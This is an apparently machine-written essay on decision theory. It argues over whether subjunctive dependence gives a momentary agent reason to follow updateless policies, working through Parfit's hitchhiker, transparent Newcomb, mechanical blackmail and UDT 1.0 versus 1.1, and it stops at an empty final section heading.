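# Subjunctive dependence as a synchronic justification for updateless policy choice

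## Momentary agents, commitment and choice in front of a predictor

Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and desires, includes cases where other people can predict the agent's choices. In such cases, an agent can benefit from being the kind that will later do something against its interests, even though doing it brings no benefit by then. Functional decision theory and updateless decision theory, which researchers interested in artificial intelligence developed from 2009 onwards, both recommend doing it. The obvious justification is that the agent must honour an earlier promise or plan. A more ambitious justification needs no earlier promise or plan. It starts from the claim that an agent, when it chooses, determines the output of its own decision procedure, and that an accurate prediction of the agent, even one made last week, depends on that same output.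 This link is called subjunctive dependence.

### The hitchhiker in the desert and in the city

The standard illustration comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, and Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give it the following numbers. A man is dying in the desert. A driver stops and offers him a ride to the city, provided he agrees to visit a cash machine when they arrive and pay her $1,000. She will have no way to enforce this once they are there, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would cost the man the equivalent of $1,000,000. (Dollars stand here for units of utility, a measure of how much the man cares about each outcome.)

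Suppose the 99% accuracy applies to both honest and false promises, so that the driver believes an honest promise 99 times in 100 and a false one once in 100. If the man is someone who will pay, his promise is honest and his expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,990. If he is someone who will not pay, his promise is false and his expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Being a payer therefore reduces his expected loss by $979,010, which gives him reason, in the desert, to wish he were one.

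By the time he reaches the city, the driver has already done her part, and nothing he does at the cash machine can send him back to the desert. Paying would only leave him $1,000 poorer. His tastes have not changed since the morning, and nothing about the driver or the bargain has surprised him. The only difference is that he has already been rescued. He could foresee this in the desert, and a man who knows he will reason this way on arrival cannot sincerely promise to pay, so the driver will most likely detect the lie and leave him there.

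### Requirements at a time and across time

It helps to treat the man in the desert and the man in the city as two momentary agents. A momentary agent, or time slice, is a person or system considered only at one moment, with the beliefs, evidence and aims it has then. The desert agent badly wants the city agent to pay, but the city agent seems to have no reason to. Whether either of them is irrational depends on what a requirement of rationality can be about.

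*If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* (Doody, 2019) distinguishes synchronic requirements, which concern how an agent ought to be at a single time, from diachronic requirements, which concern how the agent's states or choices at different times ought to fit together. A requirement is irreducibly diachronic if someone can break it without breaking any synchronic requirement. In the paper's opening example, a person pays a nickel to swap a banana for an apple, then pays another nickel to swap back, and ends up with the same banana and ten cents less. This looks foolish, but it is hard to say when the person was being foolish, since each swap may have suited what the person wanted at the time.

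It can be hard to tell from a requirement's wording whether it is diachronic or synchronic. "Follow through on the plans you made yesterday" is diachronic, because whether the agent complies today depends on a fact about yesterday. Doody points out that "Follow through on the plans you currently believe you made yesterday" is synchronic, because it refers only to a belief the agent has now.

Time-slice rationality is the view that all the basic requirements of rationality are synchronic. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden (2015) divides the view into two parts. The first, Synchronicity, is that the attitudes an agent ought to have at a time do not depend directly on the attitudes it has at other times. The past may still matter indirectly, through traces such as memories in the agent's present mind. The second, Impartiality, is that an agent's beliefs about its own attitudes at other times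 play the same role as its beliefs about other people's attitudes. So a man who knows what he thought last year should give that opinion the same weight as he would if a stranger with the same evidence had held it. Sarah Moss defends a closely related position in *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*, that there are "no essentially diachronic norms of rationality".

The main motivation is a mild internalism, on which being rational means doing what makes sense from one's own perspective, and that perspective consists of one's present mental state. Hedden adds an argument from puzzle cases about personal identity. If a teleporter destroys a woman in New York and produces exact duplicates of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco, we can work out what each duplicate ought to believe from her evidence without first deciding which, if either, is the original woman.

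The view makes it harder to explain what is irrational about inconsistency over time. Hedden's book on time-slice rationality discusses a student who wants a degree but switches her intended major from one day to the next, and it aims to show on synchronic grounds alone that she is irrational. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that this works, because on any given day she definitely wants to study a particular subject, and that fits her wish for a degree. The reviewer is inclined to think she may lack decisiveness rather than rationality. Doody offers the time-slice theorist a different reply. He argues that people want to be able to tell a flattering and believable story about their own conduct, and that much of what looks like a breach of a rule across time is really a failure to serve that present desire. Neither reply gives the hitchhiker a reason to pay unless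 the story he can tell afterwards is worth more than $1,000 to him.

### Binding the later self

The oldest solution is to precommit, which means taking a step beforehand that makes the later action certain or more attractive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) sorts such steps by how they work. Someone who keeps failing to save for retirement can join a scheme that penalises withdrawals or, if they find breaking promises painful enough, promise a friend that they will save. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Parfit imagined a man who swallows a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that a robber's threats against his children become useless.

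A time-slice theorist can accept most of this. The earlier agent serves its own aims by penalizing or removing one of the later agent's options, so the later agent faces a different choice. Each can be fully rational at its own time. If the hitchhiker could give the driver a signed contract with a $2,000 penalty for not paying, he would do so in the desert and pay in the city, and there would be no puzzle. But the story gives him no such contract. Yudkowsky and Soares object that even where a commitment device exists, arranging it takes foresight and often money, and that it seems odd for a rational agent to need one to do what it can already see is best.

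Edward McClennen and David Gauthier, the philosophers most closely associated with resolute choice, hold that adopting a plan can change what it is rational to do later even if it changes no payoffs. Verbeek, in *Justifying Rational Choice*, sets out three conditions that McClennen identified for planning over time. The first, dynamic consistency, is that an acceptable plan stays acceptable while the agent carries it out. The second is that the agent should aim at the same outcome whether it reaches that outcome by one decision or by several. The third, separability, is that the rest of a plan is acceptable at any point only if it would be acceptable as a new plan starting there.

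An agent with unstable preferences cannot satisfy all three conditions. Verbeek's example has two stages. At the first, the agent can take B or carry on, and at the second it must take A or C. If A, B and C were all available at once, it would choose A, and it prefers B to C, but once only A and C are left it prefers C. A myopic planner sets out for A and ends up with C, the outcome it least wanted at the start. A sophisticated planner foresees this and takes B. A resolute planner sets out for A and takes it at the second stage. It does better than the other two by its original preferences, but only by giving up separability.

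The hitchhiker fits the pattern, except that his preferences never shift. Let A be rescue with payment, B being left in the desert, and C rescue without payment. He prefers C throughout, but the driver's talent for detecting lies makes C almost impossible to get. The same problem arises at the second stage. If he follows separability, he judges the payment as though he had just woken up in front of the cash machine, so he refuses to give the driver $1,000 for a ride that is over. The resolute hitchhiker doesn't judge it that way. He pays because he planned to and the plan was a good one to adopt.

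Gauthier and McClennen defend this by assessing the rationality of ways of deliberating rather than single actions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports their view, the rational agent follows the deliberative procedure that best serves its concerns, even when that procedure calls for an action that does not. They apply this to Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, which has a similar structure to the hitchhiker's problem. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. You receive the money before it is time to drink, and you can keep it without drinking. Gauthier and McClennen conclude that someone who was right to adopt the plan to drink should carry it out. Many philosophers find that hard to believe. Michael Bratman, whose work on planning is often grouped with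 theirs, has since moved away from the idea that resoluteness means acting against one's current preferences. He suggests that there may be rational pressure to change those preferences.

A time-slice theorist has to reject resolute choice, at least if the plan itself is supposed to bind the agent. Suppose two men at the cash machine have identical minds. Both seem to remember planning in the desert to pay, but only one of them did. If having made the plan gives a man reason to pay, only the man who made it has that reason. Synchronicity rules this out, because the two men's present mental states are the same. A defender of resoluteness might make the rule synchronic by telling both men to do what they now believe they planned, but this conflicts with Impartiality. Under that principle, a man's belief that he once planned to pay should count no more than a belief that somebody else once planned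 for him to pay, and few people would hand over $1,000 because of the second belief.

Hedden (2013), in *Options and Diachronic Tragedy*, reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. On his account, an agent's options at a time are only the decisions it can make at that time. A sequence of actions spread over hours or years is not an option, so an agent can carry out a sequence that it regrets from start to finish without ever having chosen wrongly. Hedden compares the successive time slices to the players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two people does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both betray than if neither does. We do not infer from the bad result that the pair, taken together, chose irrationally.

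McClennen does offer the later self a reason to keep to the plan. *McClennen on Resolute Choice* interprets him as wanting a plan that the agent can defend both when planning and when choosing, because coordination over time saves resources that both selves value. This is closer to what a time-slice theorist could accept. It works well for a diet or a savings plan, where the later self still stands to gain from keeping to it. The man in the city also values his rescue enormously, but he still needs a reason to think that paying now has anything to do with it.

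Verbeek, following David Velleman, raises a separate worry, that the argument from success begs the question. Choosing a theory of rational choice because its followers do better is itself a practical choice, so it relies on some standard of rational choice before the argument has established one. The worry applies to McClennen and Gauthier, and to anyone else who recommends a decision theory because its followers end up richer.

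### Four decision theories

Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks options by what they would bring about. Like its rivals, it weights the utility of each possible outcome by a probability that depends on the option, then adds up the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* says that CDT differs in treating this dependence as "causal rather than merely evidential". At the cash machine, paying causes the man to lose $1,000 and causes nothing he wants, so CDT recommends keeping the money.

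Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks options by how good it would be to learn that one had taken them. It uses the probability of each outcome given the act and whatever else the agent has observed. On this view, a rational agent never picks an act when a more desirable one is available. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* observes that defenders of CDT have to deny this principle, attractive as it sounds, because an act can be evidence of a good outcome without helping to cause it. If a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, and smoking itself is harmless, EDT in its simple form still advises against smoking, because smoking is evidence of the lesion. In the city, EDT and CDT both recommend not paying. The man already knows he is safe, so all he would learn from having paid is that he is $1,000 poorer.

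Functional decision theory (FDT) treats a decision as the output of a decision algorithm, a mathematical function that takes an agent's situation as input and returns an action. Yudkowsky and Soares have the agent ask which output of this function would have the best outcome, supposing that everything that depends on the function would change with it. Two working calculators given the same sum show the same answer, though neither affects the other, and a good predictor and the agent are related in roughly the same way. An FDT agent smokes in the lesion case because the lesion does not model the agent's reasoning. It pays the driver because, on Yudkowsky and Soares's account, her prediction in the desert depended on what the function returns in the city.

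Updateless decision theory (UDT) goes back to Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), in which an AI's decision algorithm takes all its memories and sensory data as input. It selects an output by working out what would follow if it returned that output on that input, wherever it or something logically equivalent to it is running. It does not first discard the possibilities that the input seems to exclude. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes a version that chooses a whole policy, which is a rule specifying an action for each possible observation. The algorithm scores every policy before it looks at its input, then takes the action that the best policy prescribes for that input. "Updateless" refers to this use of the probabilities held before the observation. CDT and EDT are ordinarily updateful, which means they use probabilities that take the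 observation into account. An updateless hitchhiker in the city still gives full weight to the possibility that the driver leaves him behind, and so he pays. FDT and UDT overlap a good deal here, and Yudkowsky and Soares note that their preferred version of FDT also chooses among policies.

### Newcomb's problem, opaque and transparent

The four theories disagree most famously over Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent box A that holds $1,000 and an opaque box B. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has already filled box B and left. She put $1,000,000 in it if she predicted that the agent would take only box B, and nothing if she predicted that the agent would take both.

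EDT favours taking one box because the expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, given that the agent takes only B, and 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000, or $11,000, given that the agent takes both. CDT favours taking both because the contents of box B are fixed, and taking both yields $1,000 more whether B is full or empty. FDT favours taking one box for the same reason it favours paying the driver.

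In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher, the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent, on seeing two full boxes, would leave the $1,000 behind. When the agent sees that both boxes are full, EDT no longer recommends taking only box B, as it does in the standard version. The agent can already see the million, so taking one box is no longer evidence that it is there, and EDT agrees with CDT that the agent should take both. FDT still recommends leaving the $1,000.

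This problem has the same structure as the hitchhiker's. The driver and the predictor each provide something worth $1,000,000 if they expect the man to give up $1,000 after he has received it. Yet many people would pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the framing is responsible, since one story features a heap of visible cash and the other a death in the desert and a debt of gratitude. They conclude that intuitions this sensitive to presentation deserve little trust, but this also weakens the intuition that the hitchhiker should pay. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, accepts that nearly everyone who takes one transparent box gets a million, while most of those who take both get $1,000. He still calls taking both the rational choice, because it guarantees $1,000 more than the alternative.

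Yudkowsky and Soares answer with an argument from precommitment. CDT and EDT agents who knew that a transparent Newcomb problem was coming would bind themselves to take one box. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should also be rational to behave, predictably, as though one had. A time-slice theorist can grant that binding oneself is rational without accepting this conclusion. The agent who binds itself gets a much better chance at a million dollars by doing so, but the agent in front of two full boxes is a later one that can already see the million. Without some further premise, "act as you would have bound yourself to act" looks like resolute choice without a plan. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* more or less accepts this and proposes to explain such choices by something like "cooperating with your past self", a consideration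 from outside decision theory.

Subjunctive dependence is supposed to supply the missing premise without appealing to past selves. The man at the cash machine has only his present beliefs, evidence and aims to go on, and he is certain that he is already safe. Can a momentary agent in that position have sufficient reason of its own to pay?

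## Setting out the argument and computing a choice with it

The argument that he can has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The predictor reached her prediction by computing the agent's own decision algorithm, or something that has to agree with it.
2. In choosing, the agent controls the output of that algorithm, and therefore everything that depends on the output, including the prediction.
3. The agent should weigh its options without conditioning on what it has observed.
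4. So the best output for the agent to return now is the one it would have committed itself to return, had it been able to do so before the prediction.

When the driver studied the man in the desert, she was working out what his algorithm returns for the input "safe in the city, cash machine ahead" (premise 1). He is settling that output now, at the cash machine (premise 2), and he must not exclude the possibility that she drove off without him, even though he can see that she didn't (premise 3). So he compares an expected loss of $10,990 if his algorithm returns "pay" with $990,000 if it returns "keep the money", and he pays. In the desert he would have compared the same two figures to decide whether to bind himself, which is why the conclusion mentions commitment. But his reasoning at the cash machine doesn't rely on a commitment, and he would reach the same answer even if he had forgotten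 every plan he made in the desert.

All three premises are open to doubt. The driver may have judged the man by his blushing, without running his decision algorithm. An algorithm's output is fixed, so it is unclear what there is for him to control. And he seems to be reasoning badly if he sets aside the fact that he is alive.

Some cases need only premises 1 and 2. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, box B is opaque, so the agent has seen nothing that bears on its contents and can conclude from those two premises that it should take one box. The two premises are also enough in a prisoner's dilemma that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, in which the other player is the agent's psychological twin. Each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. An agent who believes both players are following the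 same reasoning asks how that reasoning should conclude, and cooperates. Premise 3 matters only once the agent has seen something that appears to settle the question, as the hitchhiker has.

### Where the premises come from

The four lines are a reconstruction. The people who developed these theories put the pieces forward at different times and mostly for other purposes.

Drescher's transparent boxes come from *Good and Real* (2006). According to a comment under *My Expected Value Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, Drescher also considered a predictor who follows her rule with a fixed 99% probability and otherwise does the opposite, and argued that someone who sees the million should still take only the box that contains it.

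In March 2009 Vladimir Nesov posed counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a coin. If it lands one way, she asks the agent for money. If it lands the other way, she pays the agent a much larger sum, but only if she predicts that the agent would have paid when asked. Wei Dai's post followed in August, and *Timeline of decision theory* notes that the post described what became UDT without using the name.

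*Towards a New Decision Theory* contains an early version of premises 1 and 2. Any program that calls the agent's algorithm, S, with a given input will receive whatever output the agent chooses for that input. Dai calls the resulting differences in how these programs run "computational consequences". The choice also has "logical consequences" for programs that never call S but call a different subroutine that always gives the same answer as S, or only the first bit of it. Dai then treats the physical universe as another program with S somewhere inside it. On this account, a predictor's result only has to be logically tied to the agent's, so she doesn't have to run a copy of the agent.

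Premise 3 appears in the same post, in its treatment of counterfactual mugging. Dai writes the problem as a short program in which an AI starts with $100. On heads, the predictor asks for the $100. On tails, she adds $10,000 if she predicts that the AI would pay on heads. An AI that has just seen heads still gives each branch a probability of one half. Dai lets the algorithm ignore a possibility only when nothing in it depends on the algorithm's output. If the predictor is perfect, giving is worth 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100, or $5,050, and refusing is worth $100. The AI should give even to a poor predictor, provided that giving makes the favourable prediction more likely by over one percentage point.

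Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) reached premise 2 by contrasting predictors with lesions. Suppose someone offers a CDT agent two binding commitments: to take one box, starting before the predictor makes her prediction, and to give up smoking, starting before the lesion causes cancer. The agent accepts the first and rejects the second, because only the first would do any good. Yudkowsky took this to show that Newcomb's problem and the lesion case differ in a way that matters to choice, although CDT treats them alike once the prediction has been made. Under timeless decision theory, however, the agent still chose each action based on what it had learned, so the theory lacked premise 3.

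Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, separate the two ideas that Dai had combined. The first is policy selection, which means choosing a whole policy instead of a single action. They trace it to David Gauthier, among others. The second is the logical counterfactual. When the agent imagines a different choice, it should vary the "logical output of the agent's decision algorithm" and not merely the physical behaviour of its hardware. They credit this idea to Yudkowsky and, independently, to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn.

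Two blackmail stories show why they want both. In each, a researcher can predict a wealthy AI perfectly from its source code. The researcher has a virus that will cost both of them at least $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million, and will release it only if confident that the AI will pay. In the first story, the AI can settle its policy before the researcher gets the code. A version of CDT that selects policies then recommends refusing to pay, because that policy causes the researcher not to release the virus. In the second story, the researcher has the AI's original code from the start. Nothing the AI does can now cause a different prediction, so CDT recommends paying, whether it is applied to acts or to policies.

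The second story matters a great deal to a time-slice theorist. If a policy can affect a prediction only by causing it, the agent has to adopt the policy before the prediction is made, and the later self then needs a reason to keep to it. Resolute choice faced the same problem. A logical tie between output and prediction doesn't depend on which came first, so if premise 2 is true, an agent who has never considered the matter before can start reasoning at the moment of choice.

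Yudkowsky and Soares gave the theory its present name and formula in 2017. Ben Levinstein and Soares defended it in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, published in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2020.

### What the original case rests on

These writers do not usually motivate their theories with the time-slice reading. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* introduces UDT as a remedy for dynamic inconsistency, the failure to have consistent desires over time. Soares and Fallenstein object that CDT's advice changes over time even when the agent's preferences do not. Before being copied, a CDT agent would rewrite itself to cooperate with its copy, but if it misses that chance, it will refuse to do so afterwards. Both complaints concern how an agent's choices at different times fit together, so the proposal in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, that the agent is cooperating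 with its past self, suits them better than talk of momentary agents does.

Yudkowsky and Soares rest their own case on the utility that agents achieve. They offer three arguments for taking one transparent box, from precommitment, the value of information and utility, and they say that the third gives the other two their force: "Utility has primacy". This is a claim about how agents of a certain kind tend to fare. A reader could accept it and still deny that an agent facing two full boxes has any reason to leave $1,000 behind. The numbered argument is meant to supply that reason.

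Their paper does contain all the materials for the argument, though. The agent's reasoning, as they word it, begins "The thoughts I'm currently thinking are the decision procedure" and never mentions a promise, a plan or an earlier self. They also treat an agent's later selves much as they treat other people. In one example, ten agents each receive $1,000,000 only if all ten spend $1,000 to vote, and each votes because the others are reasoning in the same way. In another, an agent who hates exercise goes to the gym today because next week's decision will be relevantly similar, so if she skips today she should expect to keep skipping. This is close to what Hedden's principle of Impartiality requires, since she is tied to next week's self in the same way that she might be tied to a stranger.

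Premise 2 is worded more strongly than anything in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. They require only that an agent who imagines acting differently should imagine changes in "all and only those things that subjunctively depend" on her output. When they discuss whether she can control a mathematical function, they put "control" in quotation marks and reply that CDT has the same difficulty with the acts of a deterministic agent. *Notes on "Can you control the past"* is more cautious still. Its author denies having controlled the past and gives the credit to "The Algorithm Omega looked at, and that I follow" (Omega is the usual name for the predictor). A momentary agent who accepts that distinction needs a further reason to credit its own choice with what the algorithm achieves.

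### The formula

To state CDT and FDT side by side, Yudkowsky and Soares give the agent a probability distribution *P*, a graph *G* whose arrows show which variables depend on which, and an observation *x*. *V* stands for the utility of the outcome. They also borrow an operation written *do* from Judea Pearl's work on causation. To apply it, the agent sets one variable to a chosen value, follows the arrows out from that variable, recalculates whatever it finds there and leaves everything else alone. CDT is then

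$$\mathrm{CDT}(P,G,x)=\underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}\big(V \mid do(\mathrm{ACT}=a),\ \mathrm{OBS}=x\big)$$

In words, the agent takes each available action *a* in turn, supposes that it performs *a*, works out the expected utility given what it has observed, and picks the action that scores highest. FDT is

$$\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x)=\underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}\big(V \mid do(\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{G},\underline{x})=a)\big)$$

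The expression with the underlined letters names a variable in the agent's model, which stands for whatever FDT returns when it receives this same model and this observation. The model therefore refers to itself, but the agent can reason about the variable without knowing its value, and a theorem of Stephen Kleene's shows how to build a program that contains an accurate description of itself.

CDT's formula intervenes on ACT, the agent's physical action. In Newcomb's problem no arrow runs from that action to the prediction, so the chance that box B is full stays the same whichever action the agent considers. FDT's formula intervenes on the output of the function, which has arrows to both the action and the prediction, so the two change together. The arrow to the prediction represents premise 1, and intervening on the function's output represents premise 2. The formula takes the arrows as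 given. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a general method for working out where the arrows should go, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

The other difference is in how the agent handles its observation. CDT conditions on it by placing "OBS = *x*" after the vertical bar, which rules out every possibility in which the agent sees something else. In FDT's formula, the observation appears only inside the name of the variable. An agent who sees *y* instead of *x* intervenes on what FDT returns for *y*, but uses the same *P*. This gives premise 3, that an FDT agent uses its observation to learn which of its possible decisions it is now making, but not to discard the possibilities in which it would have been making a different one.

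In most everyday decisions, EDT, CDT and FDT recommend the same action. They agree whenever the agent's action correlates with other things only because it causes them.

### Two full boxes

Suppose Fiona, Yudkowsky and Soares's FDT agent, faces the transparent Newcomb problem and sees that both boxes are full. The predictor is 99% accurate and fills box B only after predicting that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind.

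Fiona intervenes on the variable for what FDT returns on the input "full". Her model has another variable for what FDT returns on the input "empty". She may be unsure of that variable's value, so let *q* be her probability that she would take both boxes if B were empty.

| FDT's output on "full" | Predictor right (0.99) | Predictor wrong (0.01) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only B | B is full: $1,000,000 | B is empty: $1,000 × *q* | $990,000 + $10*q* |
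| Take both | B is empty: $1,000 × *q* | B is full: $1,001,000 | $10,010 + $990*q* |

(The paper misprints $10,010 as "$110,00".) When B is empty, Fiona gains $1,000 by taking both boxes and nothing by taking only B, so *q* ought to be 1, which makes the totals $990,010 and $11,000. Her uncertainty hardly matters, because taking one box is ahead by at least $979,010 whatever *q* is. The hitchhiker's advantage from being a payer was the same, as it should be if the two problems have the same structure.

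Fiona's predictor does not need to be nearly that accurate. If *q* is 1 and the predictor is equally reliable about one-boxers and two-boxers, taking one box has the higher expected value once the predictor's accuracy exceeds about 50.03%.

Carl conditions on the fact that B is full, so he takes both boxes. Fiona would do the same if she conditioned on what she sees. In the bottom row of the table, B is full only when the predictor has made a mistake, so once Fiona excludes the cases in which B is empty, taking both is worth $1,001,000. The expression that Yudkowsky and Soares print for this case includes the condition "OBS = full", but they don't use it in their calculation. Using it would reverse their answer. So premises 1 and 2 don't justify leaving the $1,000 without premise 3. When Schwarz says in *On Functional Decision Theory* that taking both guarantees the agent $1,000 more, he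 relies on the agent's observation that B is full, which she must set aside under premise 3.

Fiona doesn't believe that box B might be empty. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish her beliefs from the hypothetical scenarios she constructs to compare her options, which they liken to notes on scratch paper. If asked what was in the box, she would say a million dollars. If asked what would have happened had she taken both, she would say that FDT would have had to return something different, that the predictor would probably have foreseen it, and that she would probably be looking at an empty box. A defender of premise 3 can therefore let a momentary agent believe everything its evidence supports, while requiring it to choose using probabilities that are no longer its beliefs.

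### A letter from a blackmailer

In the transparent Newcomb problem, Fiona's choice makes it more likely that she would see what she is seeing. In mechanical blackmail, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Soares and Fallenstein, refusing to pay makes the victim less likely to receive the blackmail letter. A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and her victim $1,000,000 if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and once the program is running she can't stop it herself. Since she doesn't want to incriminate herself, she runs it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. The victim then receives a letter announcing that the program is running.

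Carl pays, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, so Carl is a safe target. Fiona intervenes on FDT's output for the input "letter". If the output is "pay", she almost certainly gets the letter and loses $1,000. If it is "refuse", a perfect predictor never sends the letter and she loses nothing, so she refuses.

Now suppose the blackmailer sometimes makes a mistake, and let *e* be the chance that she wrongly expects a refuser to pay. Paying still costs $1,000, because a payer always gets the letter. Refusing costs $1,000,000 × *e* on average, so Fiona refuses if *e* is below 0.1% and pays if it is above. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a 0.09% error rate, at which refusing costs $900 and Fiona refuses. They also say that she would pay at "0.011%", but refusing would then cost only $110. This appears to be a slip for 0.11%, at which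 refusing would cost $1,100.

The example at 0.09% is a severe test of the argument. Nine refusers in every ten thousand get the letter, and each of them knows that the blackmailer has misjudged them and that the program is running. By refusing, each loses $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. They accept the extra $999,000 loss for the sake of a policy that is better by $100 on average, calculated with probabilities that leave out the letter in their hands. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that Fiona refuses even when she knows about the mistake, and they explain that the kind of agent who refuses is better off. A momentary agent could reply that being that kind of agent would have been an advantage earlier but is no help to it now. To answer, a defender of the numbered argument has to hold that the agent's present choice still settles whether agents running its algorithm receive such letters.

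The case is also harder than the hitchhiker's for anyone who prefers to rely on plans. The hitchhiker agreed to pay and might feel bound by that agreement. Fiona may never have heard of the blackmailer before the letter arrived, in which case she has no earlier resolution to honour. Her reason to refuse must then come either from subjunctive dependence or from what she would have resolved had she thought of it.

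### One output or a whole policy

Fiona has so far chosen one output for one input. She treated her choice on seeing an empty box as a separate matter and gave it the probability *q*. Dai's original version of UDT, later called UDT 1.0, works the same way. In February 2010 Dai published a problem that UDT 1.0 may not be able to solve.

Omega tells you that it has copied you and numbered the copies 1 and 2. Your number is 1. Each copy must choose A or B without communicating with the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different letters and nothing otherwise.

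Copy 1 asks what would follow if the algorithm returned A on the input "1". The answer depends on what the algorithm returns on the other copy's input, "2". If copy 1 assumes that the other copy will choose the same letter, A and B are both worth nothing. If it thinks the other copy is equally likely to choose either letter, A and B are both worth $5. The options tie in both cases, and copy 2 finds the same tie. If the algorithm breaks ties alphabetically, both copies choose A and get nothing.

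UDT 1.1 fixes this by choosing a complete policy. There are four: both copies choose A, both choose B, copy 1 chooses A while copy 2 chooses B, or the reverse. The last two are worth $10 to each copy and the others are worth nothing. The remaining tie is between two policies that both work. Both copies break it by the same rule, so they choose the same policy, say "A if your number is 1, B if it is 2". Each copy then makes the choice that the policy assigns to its number.

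McAllister writes the two versions as formulas. Let *E* be a possible history of the world, *U*(*E*) its utility, and *M* the probability that the agent's mathematical intuition assigns to that history. UDT 1.0, having received input *X*, scores each output *Y*. UDT 1.1 scores each policy *f*:

$$EU_X(Y)=\sum_E M(X,Y,E)\,U(E) \qquad\qquad EU(f)=\sum_E M(f,E)\,U(E)$$

UDT 1.0 could get the copies problem right if the values in *M* made copy 1 sure that its choosing A goes with copy 2's choosing B, and made copy 2 sure that its choosing B goes with copy 1's choosing A. But whoever wrote those values into *M* would already have coordinated the copies. Dai had assumed, in words quoted in the 2024 post *UDT1.01*, that optimising the whole strategy would "somehow fall out of" choosing the best output for each input. The copies problem appeared to be a counterexample.

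*UDT1.01* explains the general problem by treating the versions of an agent in different situations as players in one large game, all with the same aims. These players can settle on an inferior outcome that none of them can improve by changing only their own choice. Suppose the payoffs were changed so that the copies get $10 each if both choose A, $6 each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. A copy that expects the other to choose B does best by choosing B itself, even though both would get more if both chose A. Comparing whole policies avoids this problem because "both choose A" is one of the policies compared.

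Yudkowsky and Soares address the distinction in two footnotes. In note 7, they say that the agent in their preferred version of FDT considers policies instead of actions, and that this matters in certain dilemmas with several agents but not in any that they discuss. In note 16, they add that the agent would intervene on the function as a whole, choose a mapping from inputs to actions, and then apply it to its own input. They leave this out of the main text for simplicity. The transparent boxes problem supports their claim that the difference doesn't matter in the dilemmas they discuss, because the best policy still has Fiona take one box when she sees the million, as she did when she chose a single output. That policy, taking only B when it is full and both boxes when it is empty, is worth $990,010. Always taking one box is worth $990,000, always taking both $11,000, and the remaining policy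 $10,010.

Soares and Fallenstein apply the word "updateless" to theories that select policies, but an agent can be updateless without selecting a policy. Fiona chose a single output in the table above and still refused to condition on the full box. Premise 3 therefore doesn't require policy selection, and someone could accept the numbered argument for single outputs while rejecting UDT 1.1.

A momentary agent can still choose a whole policy. Copy 1 can choose what the algorithm returns on "2" as well as on "1", even though it has only seen the number 1 and will never be in a position to act on "2". The right-hand formula contains no *X*, so the calculation that picks out the best policy doesn't use the agent's input. Both copies do this calculation with the same probabilities and utilities, and they get the same result for the same reason that two calculators do. Copy 1 doesn't instruct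 copy 2 or need to know what copy 2 has seen. It works out the best policy for both of them, then uses its own number to find the part that applies to it.

Someone who receives a sealed envelope can decide what to do for every message it could contain before opening it. The man at the cash machine is like someone who has already opened the envelope, but he can still do the calculation without using what he knows, as long as he still has the probabilities he needs. An agent can therefore select a policy at a single moment. This slightly changes Premise 2. The agent now controls not only the output for its own input but also the shared step at which the algorithm settles on a policy, and an accurate predictor must have tracked that step.

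Finding the best policy can take an enormous amount of calculation. An agent might make ten decisions in a row, each between two actions, and receive one of two possible observations after each of the first nine. It could then face 1,023 different situations, so it would have 2^1023 policies to compare, which is more than 10^307. *UDT1.01* calls finding the best one "ridiculously hard". It also points out that an agent who chooses a policy at the start already needs an enormous amount of information about its environment, and that descriptions of UDT seldom explain where the agent got it.

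What an agent does depends on how much of its information counts as input. Dai includes all the AI's memories and sensory data in the input, *X*. Someone could instead build certain facts into the world-programs that the agent starts from. If those programs begin with the hitchhiker already in the city, only the $1,000 depends on his choice, so even an updateless agent will keep the money.

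## Checking that the predictor runs the agent's algorithm

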